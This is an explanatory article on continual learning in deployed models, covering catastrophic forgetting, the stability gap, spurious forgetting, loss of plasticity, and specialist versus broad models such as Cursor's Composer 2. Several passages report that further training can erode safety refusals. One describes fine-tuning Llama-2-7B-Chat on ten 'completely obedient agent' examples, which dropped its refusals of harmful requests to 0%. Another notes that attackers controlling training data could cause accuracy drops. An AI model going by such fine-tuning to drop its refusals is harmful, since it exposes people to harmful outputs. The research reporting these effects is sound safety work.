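# Continual learning in deployed models: adapting to new situations without losing accuracy on familiar ones

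## What it means for a deployed model to keep learning

Continual learning is training a model in steps, on data that change over time, so that it gains new abilities and keeps the ones it had. It matters most for deployed models, which are trained models in real use whose outputs people or systems act on. Examples include spam filters, chatbots and programs that warn of failing machines. Conditions around these models keep changing after release. Further training can bring a model up to date, but it can also lower its accuracy on tasks it already did well.

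### Training, weights and release

Most of these models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic. The numbers in that chain, called weights, determine the result. During training, a program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one (the loss), and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this for thousands or billions of examples. The weights store what the network has learned, and the same weights usually serve many skills.

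Large language models go through this procedure in stages, as *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across a huge collection of text. It can then continue a passage but is poor at following instructions. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new data, in this case examples of instructions and good responses. A last stage adjusts the model towards answers that people prefer.

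Developers normally fix a model's weights after training. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, summarizes the usual cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Developers may collect user feedback and train a new version on it, but they do so away from the live system and test the result before release. The main benefit is that the tests apply to the model in use. If every conversation altered the weights, a safety evaluation from the first month would no longer describe the deployed model by the sixth.

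A frozen model, however, becomes outdated. In the same essay's hypothetical example, a coding assistant whose training ended in January has no information about a software library released in March, and it repeats a mistake on a team's code however often the team corrects it.

### Three kinds of change

Suppose a data-centre operator trains a model to predict disk failures. Every day the model receives each drive's temperature, error counts and age, and estimates the chance that the drive will fail within thirty days. Technicians replace the drives with the highest estimates. At first all the drives come from one manufacturer. This is one scenario, a set of conditions under which the model works. Three things can then happen.

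**New inputs for a known task.** The operator buys drives from a second manufacturer, and their normal temperatures and error counts differ from those of the old drives. The model must still predict which drives will fail. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) calls this domain-incremental learning and gives learning to drive in different kinds of weather as one example. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studies the same situation at Bosch, where 25 product configurations entered production over five years while earlier ones stayed in operation.

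**New categories.** The operator now wants the model to name the fault as well. The model learns to tell mechanical wear from failing electronics, and a year later a previously unrecorded third fault appears. Learning to recognize such new categories over time is called class-incremental learning. It is difficult because the model has to distinguish the new fault from the two old ones, although the new training data may contain no examples of the old ones.

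The correct answer for a familiar input can change. Suppose a model predicts drive failure from error counts, and the manufacturer issues new drive software that counts harmless retries as errors. An error count of 50, which used to precede failure, is now normal. The readings look familiar, but a model that preserves what it learned will be wrong. No rule based on the error count alone can be right for drives with the old software and drives with the new. The model must either receive the software version as an extra input or drop the old rule once the last old drive has left service.

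Drift, which covers the first and third of these cases, is a change over time in the inputs a model receives or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Much of the research has concentrated on adding knowledge without loss, which suits the disks from a second manufacturer better than the new drive software. *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, by Kanan, Mundt and colleagues, records a similar complaint that Martin Mundt made at an October 2025 seminar. He had analysed language models trained on 250 years of books, during which language and society changed so much that some knowledge became obsolete. He concluded that current tools cannot deal adequately with knowledge that needs revising.

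How much accuracy a model loses also depends on the kind of change. In their 2022 experiments, van de Ven and colleagues divided a standard set of handwritten digits into five pairs and trained a small network on one pair after another. In one version, the network answered the same two-way question throughout, such as whether a digit is even or odd. It ended with 60.1% accuracy over all the digits, where guessing would give 50%. In the other version, it had to name the digit out of ten and ended with 19.9%, roughly the score of a network that recognises only the last two digits it saw. When the digits were all mixed together in training, the same kind of network reached 98.6% on the two-way question and 98.2% on naming the digit. Training in sequence also reduced accuracy on a much harder task, naming the category of a photographed object out of a hundred. Accuracy there was 7.7% after training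 in sequence and 49.8% after training on everything together.

### Forgetting, stability and plasticity

The damage in those experiments is called catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of accuracy on earlier scenarios caused by training on later ones. It results from the order of training, because learning a later scenario changes weights that earlier answers depended on. The network is not too small, since one of the same size can learn all the digits when they are mixed together in training.

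According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), Hinton and colleagues suggested in 1986 that the many small weight changes needed for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. But experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 showed that even a little training on new data caused drastic forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen called it "catastrophic" because it was far worse than forgetting in humans.

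Stability, the ability to keep old knowledge, therefore competes with plasticity, the ability to acquire new knowledge. A frozen disk model has perfect stability and no plasticity. If it is instead trained hard on only the second manufacturer's drives, it has plenty of plasticity but may become useless on the first manufacturer's. The conflict arises when old and new knowledge share weights. An operator could avoid it by keeping a separate model for each make of drive, but each model would then learn from fewer failures.

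A language model that keeps learning risks losing its safety training as well as facts and skills. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a model's training to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else, so an update meant to teach a new programming library could weaken those refusals.

### Where new knowledge can go

Changing the existing weights is only one way to update a system. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continual Learning in Transition* that classical research assumed learning happens in the weights, during a separate training stage, and that newer systems have relaxed both assumptions. A system can store what it learns in broadly three places.

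One is the weights themselves, through fine-tuning. This can change the model's behaviour deeply, and it is also where forgetting does its damage.

Another is an adapter, a small set of added weights that developers train while the original weights stay fixed. The disk operator could train one adapter for each manufacturer and switch between them. Removing an adapter restores the original model exactly. But the system has to choose the right adapter for each input. Chen and colleagues also note that keeping knowledge in separate modules can reduce the transfer of useful knowledge between them.

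The remaining option is to leave the weights alone and put the knowledge in the model's context, the text a language model reads before answering. A coding assistant can receive the documentation for the March library along with the user's question. When a chatbot recalls a user's name from last week, the software around it has usually added a stored note to the context without changing the weights. Someone can easily delete a wrong note, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove one harmful lesson from the weights. However, the right note has to reach the model every time it is needed, and contexts grow long and repetitive. The seminar participants whose views Kanan and colleagues report thought it promising to combine the two methods, with fast learning in context followed by occasional training that moves what has proved useful into the weights. A small predictive model that takes in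 a fixed list of numbers has no such context, so the practical options for the disk model are to update its weights or use an adapter.

### Retraining on all the data

An alternative to continual learning is to train a fresh model on the old and new data together, and many companies do this. Van de Ven and colleagues report in their 2024 chapter that practitioners tend to retrain the whole network from scratch at intervals, partly because continuing from the existing weights often gives unsatisfactory results even when the old data are included.

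Continual learning differs from full retraining in the data available for training. After k scenarios, the goal of both is a low total loss L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₖ, where each term is the model's expected loss on one scenario. Full retraining can measure and reduce every term directly. In the classical statement of continual learning that Hou and colleagues give, the data for scenario k are available, but the earlier data are missing or available only in restricted form. Training must then keep the earlier terms low without full access to the data needed to measure them. Researchers therefore usually treat joint training on all the data as the target for a continual method to approach.

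Full retraining is often impractical, and cost is the best-known reason. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, puts the training of GPT-4, now an old model, at about $100 million and 100 days on 25,000 processors. That is too expensive to repeat every time a software library changes. The duration is also a problem, because even data collected right up to the start of a 100-day run are more than three months old when it ends, before any testing.

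The old data may also be unavailable. Privacy rules can forbid a company to keep customer records, and a firm that fine-tunes someone else's language model never had the original training data. At Bosch the obstacle was volume, because industrial machines produce too much sensor data to feasibly store and retrain on repeatedly. Feuerriegel found that continual learning methods predicted better there than plain fine-tuning, separate models for each configuration and several other alternatives, and cut cost-related indicators by more than 40%. Although the result comes from only one company, it is based on real maintenance records.

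These obstacles apply to some deployments much more than others. At the 2025 seminar, Christopher Kanan argued that "storage is cheap, data is abundant, compute is precious", but a factory that cannot keep its sensor readings is in nearly the opposite position. A disk model with a few dozen inputs may retrain overnight, and if the operator has kept every record, retraining is probably the sensible default. Even then, someone has to decide which records are still valid. After the change in drive software, training on the full history would mix the obsolete meaning of the error count with the current one.

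### Measuring what a model keeps

To tell whether an update helped, developers need scores for the old scenarios as well as the new one. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018) defines the two standard measures. Final average accuracy is the model's mean accuracy across all scenarios after the last round of training. Forgetting on a single scenario is the model's best earlier accuracy on it minus its current accuracy. The usual summary averages forgetting over every scenario except the latest, which the model has had no chance to forget.

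Here is an invented example, with three scenarios learned in the order A, B, C and accuracy in per cent:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A | 95 | – | – |
| After training on B | 80 | 92 | – |
| After training on C | 70 | 85 | 90 |

The final average accuracy is (70 + 85 + 90) / 3 = 81.7. Forgetting is 95 − 70 = 25 points on A and 92 − 85 = 7 points on B, so average forgetting is (25 + 7) / 2 = 16 points.

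Average accuracy and forgetting can each mislead when read alone. Van de Ven and colleagues observe that a model that scores 0 on an old scenario and 100 on a new one has the same average as a model with the scores reversed, which has learned nothing new. The average also gives every scenario equal weight. If 90% of the real inputs came from A and 5% each from B and C, the share of correct answers in use would be 71.8%, about ten points below the unweighted average. Low forgetting can hide a failure to learn. If the developers had frozen the model after A, with scores of 95, 60 and 55, its forgetting would be zero but its average only 70. For this reason the 2018 paper pairs forgetting with intransigence, the inability to learn new tasks.

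Adding categories also makes forgetting harder to measure, as *Class-incremental learning* (2020), a survey of image classification, describes. The whole task becomes harder, so accuracy on the old categories falls even when the model has forgotten nothing. For example, random guessing scores 50% with two equally common categories and 10% with ten, a drop of 40 points with no learning to lose. The survey therefore uses average accuracy, rather than the drop in accuracy, as its main measure.

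Accuracy is a poor score for the disk model because failures are so rare that a model that never gave a warning would be right about almost every drive. For large language models, the table can't have a column for every scenario the model already handles, because nobody can list them all. Running even the known tests after each update is expensive, and the seminar participants noted that evaluation can easily cost more than the fine-tuning it checks.

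## Why learning something new damages what was known

A model with two weights is enough to show forgetting. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and computes

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

In scenario A the input is (1, 1) and the correct answer is 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 give that answer. Training that starts from (0, 0) stops at (0.5, 0.5), because both weights receive the same input and rise together. In scenario B the input is (1, 0) and the correct answer is 0. The trained model predicts 0.5 there, so it needs more training.

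The usual training rule changes each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by that weight's input. In scenario B the second input is 0, so w₂ stays at 0.5 while w₁ shrinks from 0.5 to 0. The model is now right on B, but its prediction on A has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

Training on A and B together finds the weights (0, 1), which are right for both. Training on B alone does not, because B's data contain no information about w₂. As with the handwritten digits, the forgetting comes from the order of training rather than a lack of capacity.

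The size of the damage depends on how much the two inputs overlap. One update on B changes the prediction on A in proportion to the sum of the products of their inputs, here (1 × 1) + (1 × 0) = 1. If A's input had been (0, 1), the sum would be 0 and training on B would not change the prediction on A. In a larger network, the damage depends on the overlap between the patterns of activity that the two inputs produce inside it. Robert French argued in the 1990s that catastrophic forgetting is largely due to this internal overlap, as he recalls in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999). Reducing the overlap also makes a network worse at handling inputs it has not seen before, because it relies on shared patterns to do so.

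### The arithmetic experiments of 1989

McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated the problem with a network trained on addition. By French's account, they first trained it on the 17 "ones" facts (1 + 1 to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it answered them all correctly. Then they trained it on the 17 "twos" facts (2 + 1 to 2 + 9, and 1 + 2 to 9 + 2) and kept testing it on the ones. Its score on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of training on the twos, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth.

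Another of their experiments was based on a 1959 study of human memory. Barnes and Underwood had asked people to learn pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal", and then new adjectives for the same syllables. People lost the old pairs gradually, whereas the network lost them abruptly.

French attributes the severity of the forgetting to "weight cliffs", places where a small change in the weights wipes out earlier learning. The two-weight model has no cliffs, and its prediction on A falls gradually.

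According to French, however, McRae and Hetherington found that the interference disappeared if they first trained a network on a random sample from a highly regular domain. Later examples then resembled what the network had already learned and disturbed it little. Large language models start with a vast amount of such preliminary training, which matters in the dispute over model size below.

### A temporary drop after each switch

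The obvious remedy is replay, which mixes examples of earlier scenarios into the new training. Replay works in the two-weight model, but the prediction on A gets worse before it gets better. The table shows the prediction on A after each update, with a step size that halves the error on B in the first update.

| Updates | Training on B alone | Training on A and B together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
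| 1 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.563 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.531 | 0.906 |
| Eventually | 0.500 | 1.000 |

The first update is the same in both columns because the model makes no error on A yet, and without an error A's data have no effect on the weights. A's data begin to pull the weights back only once the prediction on A is wrong.

De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, found this dip in image-recognition networks and named it the stability gap. Researchers had overlooked it because they normally tested a network only after it had finished each task, whereas De Lange and colleagues tested after every update. In one experiment, a network learned 100 categories of photographs, five at a time, with replay. Its final average accuracy was 32.9%, but during training its accuracy on earlier tasks fell to lows that averaged 0.5%.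 When they tested only once every thousand updates, the average low appeared to be 3.6%.

The gap widens when tasks differ more. In another experiment, De Lange and colleagues used the same handwritten digits for three tasks and rotated the images further for each one. Raising the rotation from 10 to 80 degrees per task lowered the final average accuracy by only 6.6 percentage points, but the average minimum accuracy fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

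Methods that penalise changes to important weights also show the gap, for a similar reason. The penalty is zero when the weights have their old values, so it has no effect on the first update.

Better replay alone will probably not remove the problem. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports a severe drop in accuracy even when the network trains on the ideal combined loss for old and new tasks. The drop can also occur without a change of scenario. *Chunking* (2023) describes experiments in which data arrived in batches from an unchanged distribution. In all but one of its plots, test accuracy fell suddenly when the network started on a new batch.

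In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven extended the finding to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Their programs learned to balance a pole on a moving cart in three tasks that had the same physics but scrambled the sensor readings differently. The programs kept full access to earlier tasks and trained on them in equal shares. With all four algorithms, performance on earlier tasks still dropped sharply after at least one switch, then recovered partly or completely.

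Pusch and colleagues then looked for a better path from the old weights to the new ones, and found that in at least some cases one exists that ordinary training does not follow. In the two-weight model, the weights always add up to 1 along the straight line from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1), so the prediction on A stays correct. For two of the four algorithms, performance on the first task also stayed close to its starting level along the straight line, although actual training had caused a deep dip. For the other two, performance dropped markedly along the straight line as well.

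How much the gap matters in practice depends on whether the model is in use while it trains. An operator can avoid the dip by updating a copy of the disk model and releasing it once its accuracy has recovered. A model that learns while in use could give its worst predictions on the old drives just after a new make arrives. De Lange and colleagues add that an attacker who controls the incoming data could cause such drops on purpose.

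### Knowledge that survives but goes unused

A network that scores very low on an old task may still retain some of what it learned. Hetherington and Seidenberg tested for this by measuring how long a network took to relearn old material, a method Ebbinghaus had introduced for human memory. French reports that networks that seemed to have completely forgotten the material could often relearn it very quickly. Later work found cases in which more of the knowledge was lost.

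Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) produced a dramatic case of forgetting in a controlled experiment, described in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university and three other attributes. They trained a new language model on statements about 100,000 of these people, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same people. The fine-tuning taught the model how to answer but gave it no new facts. They then trained it to answer questions about 20,000 people absent from the earlier data.

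Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of 62,500 updates. To find out whether the facts had survived, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining did not include the test answers, so correct answers had to come from knowledge still in the weights. Even after all the training on new people, the model's accuracy on the test questions recovered to 96%.

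Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They describe performance as the sum of a model's knowledge and its "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a task. A product would be a better description, because a model that still had nearly all the facts scored only about 10% when it could not apply them.

They also fine-tuned the chatbot Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it the identity of a completely obedient agent. The share of harmful requests it resisted fell from 100% to 0%, then returned to about 99% after fine-tuning on ten examples of refusals. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, because the score covers only harmful requests, so a model that had learned to refuse everything would also do well.

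To explain why the loss is so fast, Zheng and colleagues compared the directions in which the weights moved. The first 150 updates on the new people changed the weights in much the same space as the earlier question-answering training, and appear to have undone that training. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) proposes a further explanation, that a model's alignment with a task typically reaches only the first few tokens (word fragments) of its answer. If so, a small change could spoil the opening of the answer, and a small correction could restore it.

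*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists several other studies that found models lose access to skills they still have. In one, Kotha and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning distorts a model's inference about which task it faces, rather than erasing its abilities. In another, Jiang and colleagues traced a decline across a set of tasks mainly to the model losing its ability to follow instructions.

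Operators can repair spurious forgetting more easily than real loss, but both give users wrong answers until they are repaired. Methods for preventing spurious forgetting also work only partly so far. When Zheng and colleagues kept the lowest layers fixed during the new training, accuracy rose from 11% to 44%. That was twice the best result from the other methods they tried without stored data, but far below the 96% that brief retraining recovered.

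### Networks that stop learning

Long training can also damage a network's ability to learn anything new. This is called loss of plasticity, and unlike forgetting, it affects performance on the new task. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* by training networks on a long series of tasks. Each task was to tell two categories of photographs apart, such as cats and houses, or stop signs and school buses. The researchers trained a network on each task with 250 passes through 1,200 images, then tested it on that task alone, so forgetting earlier tasks could not lower its score. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones.

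The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as or worse than a linear network, which has no intermediate layers. An earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), reports a decline from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th.

Another of the 2024 experiments more closely resembles how companies update models. A network learned 100 image categories, five at a time, and kept training on all the old images along with the new ones. At each stage, Dohare and colleagues compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same images. At first the older network did better because its earlier training helped. After 40 categories it began to lose its ability to learn, and by the end its accuracy was 5% below that of the new network. This supports the common practice of periodically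 retraining from scratch.

In the worn networks, the researchers found that many units, the small calculating elements that make up each layer, had become dormant and produced almost no output for nearly every input. In many networks, a unit with zero output also receives no correction during training, so it can remain stuck. Other units had become too similar to one another, and the weights had often grown large.

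Two existing methods reduced the loss of plasticity. One pulls all the weights slightly towards zero at each update, and the other also adds small random changes. Dohare and colleagues' own method, continual backpropagation, resets the units that contribute least. It estimates a unit's contribution by multiplying the size of its output by the total size of its outgoing weights and keeping a running average of the result. A reset unit gets new random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so the reset does not immediately disturb the network's answers. In the experiment with 100 categories, the method reset about one unit in the 512-unit final layer every 200 updates and eliminated the loss of plasticity.

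Loss of plasticity could take a long time to affect a deployed model. A disk model updated once a month, for example, would need more than 160 years to reach 2,000 updates. The experiment with 100 categories is more worrying because the decline began after eight rounds, although each round was heavy, with 200 passes through the data. Dohare and colleagues note that loss of plasticity may not occur over a small number of tasks. They did not study this in large language models because of the cost. In their tests on handwritten digits, larger networks lost less plasticity, but even the largest lost some.

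### Whether larger models forget more

Two well-known studies reached opposite conclusions about model size and forgetting. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, found that larger models forget more. They fine-tuned four sizes of the language model BLOOMZ on five writing tasks in succession, such as simplifying text and composing headlines. After each task, they tested the models' general knowledge with multiple-choice questions that the fine-tuning had not covered. They measured forgetting as the relative loss (R₀ − Rₘ) / R₀, where R₀ is the score before fine-tuning and Rₘ is the score after task m, and averaged it over the five tasks and four subject areas.

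| Weights (billions) | Score before (%) | Score after (%) | Average relative loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 27.2 | 23.8 | 9.5 |
| 1.7 | 28.7 | 24.5 | 10.7 |
| 3 | 30.0 | 24.3 | 14.6 |
| 7.1 | 33.1 | 25.6 | 18.4 |

The questions mostly had four options, so guessing would score about 25%. All four models finished near that level. The smallest began only two points above it and had almost nothing to lose, while the largest began eight points above. The larger models had more knowledge to lose in this test, which Luo and colleagues also suggest as the explanation for their bigger drops. The table is therefore poor evidence that size makes knowledge more fragile.

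Their other results suggest that earlier training is important. LLaMA and Alpaca both have about 7 billion weights, but Alpaca is a version of LLaMA that had already learned to follow a wide range of instructions. They started with similar scores, 37.3% and 39.3%, but LLaMA's average relative loss was 34.6% and Alpaca's was 18.1%. That difference is larger than the range across the four sizes of BLOOMZ.

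Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, found that larger models forget less. They worked mainly with image models pre-trained on about 14 million pictures. Each model learned to distinguish five categories, then five others. The researchers tried many learning rates and training lengths, and plotted accuracy on the old task against accuracy on the new one. They call the best combinations the forgetting frontier, which shows the highest new accuracy for each level of old accuracy. A model with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5% on the old task, and one with 86.7 million lost less than 0.5%.

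Larger size reduced forgetting only in pre-trained models. Among networks trained from scratch, the frontier was largely the same at every size. Ramasesh and colleagues checked whether pre-trained models forgot less only because they started out better at the old task. They stopped training the pre-trained models on that task once their accuracy matched that of networks trained from scratch, and the pre-trained models still forgot less. The likely reason is the overlap described at the start of this section, since different categories produced internal patterns with less in common in larger pre-trained models. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) found that a network's width has a surprisingly large effect on forgetting.

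Ramasesh and colleagues tested a task that the model had just learned, while Luo and colleagues tested broad knowledge from much earlier training. In their main experiment, Ramasesh and colleagues gave each task its own output layer, which makes forgetting easier to avoid. They also compared the models at their best training settings, whereas Luo and colleagues used one learning rate throughout. The smallest model in Luo and colleagues' study was about thirteen times the size of the largest image transformer in Ramasesh and colleagues' study. Ramasesh and colleagues saw similar benefits of scale in language models, but only in preliminary experiments.

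Overall, the evidence suggests that larger models retain more of what they know if they are well pre-trained, although a more capable model has more to lose. Ramasesh and colleagues controlled for starting accuracy, and the comparison by Luo and colleagues is weak on this point. Neither study tested models close to the size of today's largest.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has moved away from a single rule about model size. In a 2025 comparison by Haque, listed in the survey table of *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, some models declined sharply and others hardly changed, depending on their architecture and the quality of their pre-training. In their 2026 survey, Hou and colleagues limit the finding of Luo and colleagues to models of 1 to 7 billion weights. They also treat part of the measured loss in language models as spurious forgetting. Real and spurious forgetting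 both lower benchmark scores, so telling them apart requires a recovery test.

Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for the overlap directly in a Llama model with 3 billion weights, in *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*. They estimated how much each weight contributed to the model's output on two tasks, summarising text and completing code. The most important weights for the two tasks were largely different when they fine-tuned a separate copy on each task, but overlapped much more when they fine-tuned a single copy on one task after the other. Learning to complete code had probably changed weights that summarising relied on, much as scenario B changed w₁. The comparison covers only one pair of tasks, and greater overlap does not by itself prove that the shared weights caused the forgetting.

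## Choosing between one broad model and several specialised ones

Before choosing how to update a model, a developer must decide how much one model should cover. The disk operator could train one broad model on every make of drive. It could train a specialist for the most common make and replace all other drives on a fixed schedule. Or it could train a specialist for every make and add a router (a rule or small model that assigns each drive to a specialist).

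If a rise in unreadable sectors precedes failure in every make of drive, a broad model can learn this from all the failures together, and what it learns may carry over to a new make. A specialist devotes its weights and training to a narrow range, so it can be more accurate there, or match a broad model while being smaller and faster. Keeping several specialists prevents interference because they share no weights, but each learns from fewer failures. Someone also has to maintain them all, and the router sometimes chooses the wrong one.

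### How common unfamiliar cases are

In an invented example, a specialist model is right on 98% of familiar cases and 55% of unfamiliar ones, while a broad model is right on 95% and 80%. Their overall accuracy depends on what share of cases in real use are unfamiliar.

| Unfamiliar share of cases (%) | Specialist's accuracy (%) | Broad model's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0 | 95.0 |
| 5 | 95.9 | 94.3 |
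| 10.7 | 93.4 | 93.4 |
| 20 | 89.4 | 92.0 |

The specialist leads by 3 points on familiar cases and trails by 25 on unfamiliar ones, so the two models break even at a share of 3 / (3 + 25), or about 10.7%. If an error on an unfamiliar case costs ten times as much as one on a familiar case, the 25-point gap counts ten times over. The break-even share falls to 3 / (3 + 250), or about 1.2%. In general it is

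a / (a + cb)

where a is the specialist's lead on familiar cases, b is the broad model's lead on unfamiliar cases, and c is how many times more an unfamiliar error costs.

A threshold as low as 1.2% is hard to check because a sample of 1,000 cases would contain 12 unfamiliar ones on average, but could easily contain 6 or 20 by chance. The share of unfamiliar cases also changes over time. If new makes replace 1% of the fleet each month, a specialist that was the right choice at release stops being so in the eleventh month, when the share passes the 10.7% threshold.

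### Sharing across product configurations at Bosch

The Bosch study, with its 25 product configurations over five years, compares shared and separate models on real maintenance records. Feuerriegel tested continual learning methods against several alternatives:

- One model per configuration, which rules out interference but shares nothing.
- Plain fine-tuning, which shares weights but does nothing to protect earlier learning.
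- Online learning, which updates a model as each new record or small batch arrives.
- Domain adaptation, which adjusts a model built for one set of conditions to work in another.

The study combined continual learning with robust optimization, which means choosing decisions that hold up across a range of plausible values instead of relying on a single estimate. For example, a maintenance planner might choose a schedule whose cost stays acceptable even if failures are somewhat more likely than predicted. The continual methods beat the alternatives on both prediction and cost, reducing cost-related indicators by more than 40%, as mentioned earlier.

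The comparison with separate models is the most informative because a model that serves a single configuration has nothing to forget when another enters production. If a shared model still does better, what it learns about failures in one configuration probably helps with failures in others, and by enough to outweigh the interference. Its lead over plain fine-tuning suggests that sharing helps only with some protection for what the model learned earlier.

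The 40% cut in maintenance costs does not necessarily mean 40% fewer wrong predictions, because costs also depend on what planners do with the predictions. The configurations also all came from one company, so they probably had much of their engineering in common. A few may have had enough recorded failures to do better with their own models, which an overall result would not show.

A single model is harder to share between machines the more they differ. According to *FreqCondNorm* (2026), fault models trained on one dataset routinely get worse on a different machine, sensor arrangement or load, which is a reason to want a broad model. But readings from different machines may not be comparable. Jet engine data may contain one reading per second, while sensors on a vibrating bearing take about 100,000. Ten consecutive readings cover ten seconds for the engine and a ten-thousandth of a second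 for the bearing, yet a standard component of these networks treats both alike. Earlier broad models for maintenance avoided the problem by training on a narrow band of sampling rates, typically from bearings alone, so they were less broad than they appeared.

Disk data have a milder form of the same problem. The storage company Backblaze publishes hard-drive records covering many drive models, and Hurtado, Salvati and colleagues (2023) note in *Continual learning for predictive maintenance* that data from different drive models are not fully compatible.

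A developer can also have several specialised networks share one component. *Continual learning for rotating machinery fault diagnosis* (2025) describes a system in which a shared component extracts patterns from the sensor data and several small networks classify the fault. Each small network is trained on one set of operating conditions or a group of such sets, and the system averages the probabilities from the networks that apply. Training one small network cannot alter the others, but any later change to the shared component would affect all of them.

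### Keeping many specialists current

*Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes a system that has run in car-industry factories since 2023 and manages more than 200 pairs of models on ten production lines. Maintaining them takes an average of 3.2 rounds of retraining per product each quarter, and each model takes one to two hours to train. Only 78% of the retrained models pass a test on past data.

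If each pair serves one product, 200 pairs need about 640 rounds of retraining a quarter, and about 140 of those produce a model that fails the test. The computing is modest, roughly what one machine could do running day and night. Most of the work is noticing that a model needs retraining, checking the data, testing the result and providing a fallback until the new model is ready, which in these factories is a conventional feedback controller. The paper's system automates most of this work, so running many specialised models is feasible, but an operator without such a system would find 640 rounds a quarter hard to manage.

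### Composer 2, a model specialised for programming

The best-documented recent case for specialising comes from Cursor, a company that makes programming software with a built-in AI agent. Its model Composer 2, released in March 2026, does only software engineering. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started from Kimi K2.5, a broad model with openly available weights, and trained it further in two phases.

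In the first phase, Cursor continued pre-training the model on a large collection of data, mostly code. It did most of this on passages of up to 32,000 tokens, then extended the length to 256,000 so that the model could work with large projects, and finished with a short round of fine-tuning on specific coding tasks.

The second phase was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted each task several times. Scores depended on whether the code was correct, concise and well engineered, with a penalty for effort that was heaviest on easy tasks. The model worked in a close copy of Cursor's product, with the same tools the released model would use.

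Cursor tested the result on two public benchmarks and one of its own. SWE-bench Multilingual consists of reported problems in public software projects, and Terminal-Bench of tasks done through typed commands. CursorBench comes from real working sessions of Cursor's engineers. Its requests are shorter and vaguer than those in public benchmarks, with a median length of 390 characters. They also need larger changes, with a median of 181 lines compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench.

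| Model | CursorBench (%) | SWE-bench Multilingual (%) | Terminal-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (starting point) | 36.0 | 65.1 / 73.0 | 47.3 / 50.8 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 / 77.8 | 58.0 / 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 / 75.1 |

Where the table has two figures, the first comes from Cursor's tests and the second was reported by the model's developer. The exception is Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, where the first figure comes from the public leaderboard.

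Composer 2 scored 25 points higher on CursorBench than the Kimi model it started from. On SWE-bench Multilingual it gained 8.6 points by Cursor's measurement, but only 0.7 over the score that Kimi's developer reported. As expected of a specialist, it improved most on the tasks that most resembled its training. Some of the improvement may reflect practice with Cursor's tools more than better programming. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that some tools are hard to describe to a model in a prompt and that training can teach the model the best way to use them.

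All three benchmarks test programming, so they don't measure how much ability Composer 2 lost on other tasks. That loss may not matter much for a product that only writes software. Cursor controls where people use the model, which keeps the unfamiliar share in the break-even calculation small.

### Whether limited capacity favours one job

Cassano also favours specialising because a model's weights, like a storage drive, can hold only a limited amount of information. Cursor cares only about software engineering inside its own product, so he argues that it should use all of that space for this one job. He also credits specialisation for Composer's price, which he puts at about a tenth of what Claude Opus and other coding models cost.

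His interviewer, Sonya Huang of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, objected that small models built only for code had once seemed promising, but larger models trained on all kinds of text overtook them, even at coding. Cassano replied that the large laboratories also train heavily on code, so their general models are already partly specialised. He argued that a model of fixed capacity would have to lose other things to take in still more coding data.

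Capacity is finite, but Cursor's results do not show that it limited Kimi K2.5. A fair test would train two copies of Kimi on the same amount of coding data, with only one copy also continuing to train on other subjects. If capacity were the constraint, the copy trained only on code would end up better at code. Cursor's published comparison is with Kimi as released, which had none of the extra training, so the gain could come from more training, realistic practice or the narrower focus.

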